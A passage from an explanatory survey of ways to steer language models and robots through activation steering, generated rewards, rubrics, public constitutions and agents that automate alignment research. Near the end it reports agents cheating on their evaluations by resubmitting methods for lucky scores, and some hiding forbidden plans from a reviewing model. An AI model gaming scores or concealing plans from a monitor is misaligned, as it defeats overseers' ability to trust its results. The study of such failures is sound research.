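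Contrastive weight steering suppressed every trait more than plain task vectors did, but in two of the six cases it ruined the model's ability to do maths. When it stopped Llama from hallucinating, Llama's maths accuracy fell from 77.1% to 0.3%. The same model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 68.3% to 64.2%, so a developer who ran only MMLU would have missed the failure.

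The test may be unfair to some of the methods. Perin and colleagues chose each method's strength by how well it increased the trait, then reversed the sign to suppress it. If they had tuned contrastive weight steering for suppression, they might have found a weaker setting that preserved the model's maths performance, and steering might have worked better at another strength.

### Steering during training to prevent a trait

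Fine-tuning a model for one purpose can give it unwanted traits. Preventative steering adds the persona vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning, then removes it before anyone uses the model. With the vector in place, the weights learn less of the trait. Suppose the training data would normally push the hidden state 2 units towards flattery. If the vector already adds 1.5 units, training needs to supply only the other 0.5, which is all that remains after the vector is removed.

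Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested preventative steering on three models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Fine-tuning the models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers raised the corresponding trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. With preventative steering at the greatest strength tested, sycophancy ended at 27.9% in Llama 3.1 8B, 59.8% in Qwen 2.5 7B and 76.4% in Qwen 2.5 14B. Hallucination never fell below 70% and was still 94.6% in Llama.

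The steering had little effect on MMLU scores or the text's coherence, but it changed how often the models complied with harmful requests. When it targeted hallucination, compliance on one standard safety test fell from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama and from 91.2% to 6.3% in the larger Qwen model. Fine-tuning on hallucinated answers had apparently weakened the models' refusals, and the steering may mostly have counteracted that. When it targeted sycophancy, the changes were mostly smaller, and their direction varied between safety tests. For the larger Qwen model, compliance was unchanged on one test, fell from 67% to 61% on another and rose from 42% to 59% on a third. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so some of the smaller shifts may be noise.

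Inoculation prompting is a similar method that uses only words. The training examples include an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, and developers leave it out when people use the model. The model may learn to show the trait only when asked. According to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the instruction has to match the trait in meaning, and it can affect other traits too. In one experiment, inoculating a model against answering in Spanish also changed how much it learned to write in capital letters, and the researchers don't know why.

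### Steering compared with a written instruction

A much simpler way to change a model's behaviour is to ask for the change in the prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning and steering on sets of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The methods that needed training used up to 144 examples per concept, half of which expressed the concept. A language model wrote the instructions for the prompting method. Another model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's request and reading fluently. The table shows the harmonic mean of the three scores, which is zero if any of them is zero.

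| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 0.68 | – |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Steering with a vector trained on the examples (ReFT-r1) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Steering with a difference between averages | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Steering with a sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |

A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that splits hidden states into thousands of features, which a language model labels. Prompting improved greatly with the larger model, but steering did not, even though the researchers picked the best of 14 steering strengths for each concept.

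Later research has improved steering but hasn't changed this ranking. Part of the problem with sparse autoencoders was the choice of features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) nearly tripled their score by choosing features for their effect on the output, and *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) brought their performance close to LoRA's. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports AxBench scores 48% to 70% higher than those of the best competing steering method, but prompting still did better.

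AxBench is a limited guide to behaviour because many of its concepts are particular words or topics, which are easy to request in a prompt. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu et al., 2026) tested personality and sentiment as well as language features. Prompting again did best overall, averaging about 3.0, compared with about 2.4 for the best steering method on personality. Steering matched or beat prompting only when the request was very general. *RealControlBench* (2026), which also covers reasoning and the use of software tools, found that no method was consistently best and that prompting remained strong.

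A later instruction can contradict an earlier one, and these averages don't measure that weakness. Perin and colleagues prompted for the bad trait, and their weight edits still suppressed it. They didn't test whether an opposing instruction would also have suppressed it, so the size of the weight edits' advantage is unknown.

### Choosing the strength

Steering a model too strongly makes it incoherent. In AxBench, raising the steering strength made models worse at following the user's request, whichever method was used. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), 190 participants gave more than 7,000 ratings to text steered towards six emotions. Five of the emotions seemed more intense as the strength rose, but above about 0.15 on the study's scale, the text usually became harder to understand.

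Steering one behaviour can also change others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured 67 behaviours in three models and found that side effects were widespread. They were often lopsided, so steering towards one behaviour might increase a second even though steering towards the second reduced the first. The researchers could forecast many of these effects before steering, so a developer could at least warn a user who was about to cause one.

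Software can also choose the steering strength. *PERSONA* (2026) describes a system that predicts how much personality steering each question needs. The system set the strength close to zero for general-knowledge questions, where personality hardly matters.

### What the person has to supply

| Method | The person's contribution | What engineers or software must add |
|---|---|---|
| Rule rewriting | A picture, an altered copy and a marked region | The layer to change |
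| Task vector | Many examples of a behaviour | Fine-tuning and a strength |
| Contrastive weight steering | Examples of a behaviour and of its opposite | Two rounds of fine-tuning and a strength |
| Persona vector | A description of a trait | Contrasting prompts, a judge, a layer and a strength |
| Slider | A position between two extremes | A ready-made vector and a safe range |

Describing a trait takes no technical knowledge, but a short description leaves much unspecified. On the persona-vector questions, Perin and colleagues' edit cut Llama's sycophancy score from 92.1 to 14.6. On separate tests of agreement with a user's opinions about philosophy, politics or language technology, the score fell by only 3 to 8 points. These tests had a different format, which may explain some of the gap. Still, someone who wanted the model to stop agreeing with everybody would have got a much smaller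 change than the first result suggests.

All of these methods require access to the model's weights or hidden states. Someone with that access can also weaken the model's safety training, even by accident, so there is a case for restricting it to people who can test the result.

### People at the slider

Lay people can set a strength without having that access themselves. In *Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues, 2025), 14 people planned gifts, a holiday, a restaurant meal and recipes with four versions of a chatbot. Each task involved one preference, such as luxury or low cost, which participants had rated beforehand. One version had a slider for the preference. In another, people chose between pairs of answers until the strength settled. A third inferred the strength from their complaints during the conversation, and the fourth relied on prompts alone.

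The table shows two correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none.

| Version | Steering strength and the chatbot's answers | The person's preference and the chatbot's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Slider | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Choosing between pairs | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| Inferred from complaints | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Prompts only | – | 0.11 |

The version that best matched people's preferences was the one where the steering strength had almost no relationship with the answers. It probably matched well because people corrected it in words. For example, the system mistakenly settled on a low budget for one participant, who then kept asking for things like "reputable or designer options". The good match is therefore evidence for steering and prompting together, not for steering alone.

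The slider also showed people which preference the researchers were measuring, while people who used only prompts had to think of it themselves. That is a benefit, but a labelled menu might provide it too. Participants did not rate the steered versions significantly higher for satisfaction, control or likelihood of use, but they did expect those versions to remember their preferences better. Six people liked the slider best, five preferred to let the system infer the strength, and three preferred choosing between pairs.

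Bo and colleagues chose the preferences in advance, whereas *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) derives them from the model's drafts. The program generates several drafts of a text, finds and labels up to three ways in which they differ most, and gives the writer a slider for each. Writers can also type in a quality of their own, which the program turns into a new steering vector in about 19 seconds.

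Sixteen people compared the slider interface with one that had only prompts. They reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with the sliders, and about the same success. They found the suggested changes useful, but 15 of the 16 disagreed that they would have thought to ask for them in a prompt. Sliders can therefore help people who don't know what to ask for, as well as those who can't put it into words. Mistakes also do little harm, because a bad setting affects only the writer's own draft and the writer can reset the slider with one click.

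## Turning ordinary language into objectives and weight changes

People can use ordinary language to ask for almost any change to a model, whereas a slider only adjusts a quality that somebody has already chosen. Training can't use a sentence directly as an objective, so the request first has to be translated into data, a formula or new weights. Engineers used to do this translation, and language models can now do much of it. That might give people without technical training as much influence over a model as an engineer has, provided the translation is faithful and they can tell when it isn't.

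### A lawyer talks to a practitioner

Chen and colleagues illustrate human translation with three invented remarks by a lawyer about a model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. After each remark, a practitioner has to choose an update.

In the first, the lawyer says that the data doesn't seem representative of the population because it has too few people from a minority group. Chen and colleagues call this a straightforward case. Collecting more records may cost too much, so the practitioner might reweight the existing ones until the groups balance. But balancing the groups is not the same as making the data representative. Suppose 50 of 1,000 records come from a group that makes up 20% of the population. Counting each of those records 4.75 times would match the group's share of the population, while balancing the groups would require counting each one 19 times. Neither change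 adds information about the group, and both magnify any errors in those 50 records.

Next, the lawyer says that a factor "usually has limited importance for predicting recidivism". The practitioner can generate data in which the factor doesn't correlate with reoffending, or penalise the model's gradient with respect to it, as Ross and colleagues did with the grey squares. But the lawyer may be making a factual claim, which the practitioner could check against the records, or may mean that courts shouldn't consider the factor at all. "Usually" allows for exceptions, while a strong penalty suppresses the factor in every case. Neither update necessarily stops the model from relying on another feature that correlates with the factor.

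The last remark is "I have a general sense of what the model should not do." If the lawyer will answer a series of questions, the practitioner can ask whether pairs of people deserve the same treatment and fit a penalty to the answers. If the lawyer has less time and the model is simple, the lawyer can try editing it directly. The choice of method may therefore depend on how much time the lawyer has, although the two methods could easily produce different models.

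A human translator can at least ask what the lawyer meant, and Chen and colleagues expect several rounds of conversation. They point out that open questions may produce answers the practitioner can't use, while multiple-choice questions limit the expert to options somebody else thought of. If several experts disagree, any rule for combining their answers will favour some over others.

### Language models that write reward code

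Reward functions are a natural job for an automatic translator, because they are short programs and language models write code well. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave GPT-4 a one-sentence description of a robot's task and the part of the simulator's code that lists what the program can measure. GPT-4 then wrote the reward. For a robotic hand that has to turn an object, one version was

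$$R = 0.5\,r_{\text{rotation}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{distance}} - 0.2\,r_{\text{spin}}$$

The first term grows as the object nears the right orientation, the second grows as the fingertips get closer to the object, and the third penalises spinning it too fast.

Eureka generates 16 reward functions, trains a robot controller on each and keeps the best. GPT-4 then receives a summary of how each term in that function changed during training and writes 16 more. With five rounds in each of five separate runs, Eureka could try up to 400 reward functions for one task.

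On 24 of 29 simulated tasks, the resulting controllers matched or beat those trained on rewards written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. Ma and colleagues describe this as outperforming human experts on 83% of the tasks, but that figure seems to include ties. The result is still impressive, since trained people often make mistakes when they write rewards by hand.

However, Eureka picks the best reward with a fitness function, a program that scores how well the robot did. For 20 of the tasks, this program mostly checked whether the objects ended up in the right place. Someone had already written those checks, so the goal was stated in code as well as in the sentence.

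*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) has GPT-4 write the reward from a user's one-sentence goal and an expert's compact code description of the robot's surroundings. It doesn't use a fitness function to choose among rewards. If the reward code crashes, GPT-4 gets the error message and tries again, which cut the share of faulty programs from 10% to almost none. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the rewards did about as well as expert-written ones or better.

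After training, the user watches a video of the robot and comments in plain language. When Xie and colleagues wanted a four-legged robot to lie down, it did so upside down. A comment on the correct orientation of its body led to a new reward, and the robot then learned the intended pose. On a harder task, stacking one cube on another, comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% in some runs. Comments helped less when the first reward was poor.

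The researchers wrote these comments themselves, looking only at the videos and the learning curves, so their experiment shows that comments with no technical content can be enough, but not that lay people would write equally useful ones. Ma and colleagues also replaced Eureka's automatic summaries with everyday comments to teach a humanoid robot to run. Although this robot was slower than the original Eureka robot, most of 20 students preferred its gait. The students only judged the videos and did not write the comments.

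Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know what a reward should take into account but are worse at combining those things into a formula. When Eureka started from a human-written reward, its result beat both that reward and the one it produced without help on every task they tried. If they are right, a translator supplies the formula, which is the part people find hardest.

### Reaching the goal in the wrong way

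Most automatic checks on reward code test only whether the code works, not whether it rewards what the user wants. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) describes tests of whether the program runs and returns output of the right type and shape. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) filters out invalid programs. In one of its examples, a user wants a household robot to avoid a stool on its way to pick up an egg, but reward code that ignored the stool would still run.

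Someone who programs could find the omission by reading the code. The generated rewards in *Text2Touch* (2025), a study of robot hands with a sense of touch, had about a quarter as many lines as the human-written reward, used about a tenth as many variables, and worked better. But a person who can't read code has to judge the reward by what the robot does.

A fitness function can miss problems that are obvious on video. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) asked for a humanoid robot that walks up to a package, stands behind it and pushes it to a target while keeping contact. The robot trained with Eureka's reward threw the package instead. The fitness function counted this as a success because the package reached the target.

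Their own system, RDA, has a language model that can interpret video watch the robot and score each part of the instruction. In one round, it noticed that the robot was pushing with its torso instead of its hands. It then rewrote the reward so that moving the package earned points only in proportion to

$$\min(\text{left-hand contact},\ \text{right-hand contact})$$

If one hand barely touches the package, the minimum is close to zero, however firmly the other pushes. On this task, RDA's score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the rounds, compared with 0.28 for Eureka and 0.08 for the human-written reward. The comparison is unfair to the human-written reward, because its designers had never seen the instruction, which Lee and colleagues wrote themselves. Also, another language model assigned the scores, rather than people.

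The results in *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) are a reason to be wary of such judges. The paper compared six reward-writing methods on tasks such as making a robot dog trot, using both a video-watching model and direct measurements from the simulator. The model gave one method's trot 4.61 out of 5, although the trot's measured accuracy was 9.8%. Another method got 3.94 with a measured accuracy of zero. The accuracy measure also includes speed and smoothness, so a recognisable trot at the wrong speed could score badly. Even so, a user who saw only the model's scores would have thought that both methods had nearly succeeded.

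ROOT's own rewards reached 86.8% on the trot, the best of the six. But when people compared videos, they preferred ROOT's robots to those from other methods only 51% to 63% of the time, and the lower figure is barely above chance.

Non-experts can judge a robot's behaviour more easily than a chatbot's. Anyone can see from a short video that a robot is throwing a package, whereas a chatbot's behaviour is spread over millions of conversations, of which each user sees only a few.

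### Rules and rubrics for chatbots

For chatbots, the equivalent of reward code is a set of written criteria that another language model uses to grade answers. OpenAI researchers developed an early version in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). They wrote short true-or-false statements about an answer, such as that it contains an apology or is judgemental. They also wrote rules for ranking answers. For example, if a request calls for a refusal, a brief apology and refusal ranks above a lecture.

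A grader model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true of an answer. The total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{RM}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

where $R_{\text{RM}}$ is the score from an ordinary reward model. A program fits the weights $w_i$ so that answers that rank higher under the rules get a higher total.

The researchers wanted rules partly because labels had not captured their intent. Some annotators had preferred answers about self-harm that gave the number of an American hotline, which doesn't help users in other countries. Fixing this with labels could mean collecting many comparisons again, while rewriting a rule is quick.

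The model trained with rules scored 97.1 out of 100 on a measure that combines avoiding unsafe answers with avoiding needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human feedback. This is unusually direct evidence that a written objective can work better than human labels for training a language model. But specialists wrote the rules, and the test measured compliance with the OpenAI policy that the rules were meant to express.

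*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to questions in medicine and science, with a separate list of criteria for each question. If $c_j$ is 1 when an answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for advising an emergency call, 3 for asking about medication and 2 for plain wording. An answer that does everything except ask about medication gets 7/10, or 0.7. The model can earn the remaining 0.3 by asking, even if the patient has already listed their medication.

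Training on rubrics improved scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, by up to 31% compared with training on overall marks that a grader gave without a rubric. Letting the grader read the whole rubric and choose a single score worked better than calculating the score with a formula. Language models wrote the rubrics for this experiment, but HealthBench shows that experts without machine-learning training can write them too, since 262 physicians helped produce its more than 48,000 criteria.

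A doctor can read a rubric, give the grader a few sample answers and see whether its marks make sense. That is a much better check than reading reward code, but it doesn't show what a model will do after thousands of training steps that optimize for high marks.

### Principles written by the public

If ordinary sentences can serve as an objective, the public could write some of them. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a list of principles it calls a constitution. In the original version of this method, a model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and these choices then train a reward model, so the principle replaces many human comparisons.

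In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to help write such a list. Participants contributed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on other people's statements. Staff removed duplicates, merged similar statements, kept those with broad support and reworded them as instructions for comparing answers. About half of the ideas in the final list overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution.

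*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) compares a model trained on the public's principles with one trained on Anthropic's. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, such as age and disability. The two models performed equally well on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. When asked about contentious topics, the model trained on the public's principles tended to reframe them positively instead of refusing to answer.

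These participants needed no technical knowledge, and their words affected the training objective. But each person's influence was tiny, and after the vote, staff chose how to merge and reword the statements used to train the model. A participant could look for their statement in the final list but would have struggled to find its effect in the model's answers. The tests measured general qualities such as bias, not whether the voters thought the model did what they had asked.

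In 2025, OpenAI instead asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge chatbot answers and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The participants largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed parts of it in response to some of the disagreements. A change to a published document is easy to check, but the models still have to learn to follow the new wording.

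### Patches and generated adapters

A sentence can also correct a model without becoming a reward. *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2022) describes classifiers that accept corrections such as "if something is described as the bomb, then it is good". One part of the system, the gate, estimates the probability $g$ that the patch applies to a given text. Another part works out the answer that the patch implies. The final prediction is

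$$p = g\,p_{\text{patch}} + (1-g)\,p_{\text{original}}$$

Suppose a restaurant review calls the tacos "the bomb". The original model gives the review a 30% chance of being positive, while the patch implies 95%. If the gate is 90% sure that the patch applies, the prediction is $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.3$, or 88.5%.

Engineers first train the model on artificial examples to use patches in general, so adding a new patch requires no further training. One to seven patches raised accuracy on parts of a collection of real reviews by about 1 to 4 percentage points. Ordinary training could require as many as 100 labelled examples to match the accuracy of a small set of patches.

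That makes patches one of the clearest cases of a sentence replacing many labels. The person who wrote a patch can also easily see which texts its gate selects, and delete the patch if it selects the wrong ones. But patches work best when the correction fits in one conditional sentence about a narrow task.

Text-to-LoRA, which Charakorn and colleagues introduced in 2025, converts a description directly into weights. It builds on LoRA adapters, whose addition to a weight matrix $W$ is the product of two much smaller matrices. Normally, gradient descent has to find these matrices. Text-to-LoRA instead trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, to produce them from a task description $t$. *PRISP* (2026), which applies lightweight adapters to personalisation, summarises the idea as

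$$\{(A_t^l, B_t^l)\}_{l=1}^{L} = H_\psi(t), \qquad \tilde{W}^l = W^l + B_t^l A_t^l$$

Here $H_\psi$ is the hypernetwork and $l$ indexes the layers it changes. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 8 adds only $2 \times 8 \times 4{,}096 = 65{,}536$ numbers, few enough for a network to generate in a single pass.

The hypernetwork learns from hundreds of tasks with known descriptions and can then handle some new ones. Charakorn and colleagues found that, on standard tests of skills such as reasoning and mathematics, the adapters it generated did better on average than putting the description in the prompt. These adapters did only slightly better than a single adapter trained on all the tasks together, so much of the benefit may have come from training on many tasks rather than from the particular description. A language model wrote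 the descriptions, and the researchers warn that carelessly written ones could give worse results.

Text-to-LoRA requires the least input from its user of all these translators, but its output is the hardest to check. People can read a rubric or a patch, but nobody can look at 65,536 numbers and tell whether they match a sentence. The user has to try the adapted model on enough examples to find out.

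### Agents that design the training

AI agents can now do more of the practitioner's job, including choosing whether to change the data or the objective. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that fine-tunes language models to reduce problems such as sycophancy and political bias with minimal human intervention. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested a more elaborate system on ten problems, including sycophancy, deception and inventing facts. The version on Anthropic's blog has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

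Five agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, work on a problem in parallel. They get a written definition of the unwanted behaviour and the names of three to five benchmarks that measure it, but none of the test questions. Each agent reads earlier research, proposes a training method and writes it up as a short paper. A monitor checks that the code matches the paper. The agent then trains a small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program tests the result. The agents share their findings and continue for up to 48 hours.

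For each benchmark, the score is the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the new method closes:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't succeed by ignoring one benchmark. Methods that significantly reduce the model's general abilities don't count.

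The best methods improved all ten behaviours, including on a benchmark the agents had not been told about. The gains persisted in models up to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the originals in almost every comparison.

For comparison with the agents, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. In another test, giving agents a human idea to start from did not clearly change their results.

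Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six researchers closed an average of 20%. It also reports that the agents' best method performed 20% better than the best human proposal, a much smaller lead. The researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which may have scored well by luck. For these reasons, Chen, Wen and Kirchner say they don't regard this as a direct comparison.

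The study also has some evidence on whether changing the objective or the data works better. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner restricted one or the other, they concluded that the objective mattered more. Yet in a later experiment on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, an agent that could only create training data did nearly as well as a full production process. Its roughly 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Neither result settles the question, since the first comes from a single run and the second experiment didn't test an agent that could change the objective.

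These agents do the engineer's work, but a person still has to decide what to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner define sycophancy as giving in to a user's stated belief instead of sticking to the truth. A chatbot could stop doing that and still overpraise every poem it is shown. Someone who complained about such flattery would need a benchmark for it before the agents could work on the problem. Training against a single benchmark also didn't produce improvements that carried over to other tests.

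A non-expert would also find it hard to tell how an agent had achieved its score. The short papers make each method easier to follow, but mainly for readers who know machine learning. Another model reviewed 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, but some agents had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods the researchers reported involved cheating, though the researchers warn that future agents might hide it better.

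### Putting the same words in a prompt

Anyone who can describe a change to a translator can also type it into a chatbot, which is usually the better choice for everyday requests such as shorter answers or less praise. The person can see from the next reply whether the request worked, and rephrase it if it didn't. Xie and colleagues had to finish a full round of training before they saw that their robot lay down the wrong way up.

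Prompts also did best in AxBench. Text-to-LoRA outperformed prompting, but on tests of skill, where training on similar tasks helps, and not on requests about manner or tone.

Changing the weights makes more sense than writing a prompt when the same instruction has to apply every time. A long prompt slows the model down and leaves less room for other text, while *LoRA* (2021) reports that its adapters do neither. A later message can also contradict a prompt, which is a serious weakness if the instruction is a safety rule. Some systems can't take instructions at all. The controllers that Eureka trains respond to positions and speeds, not words, so an instruction has to be turned into a reward before it can affect them.

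A chatbot developer can test an instruction in the prompt before paying to train the model on it. If the model misreads the instruction, the developer can correct the wording. A good result is less conclusive, because a model that follows an instruction in its prompt may still learn something different from a reward based on the same instruction.
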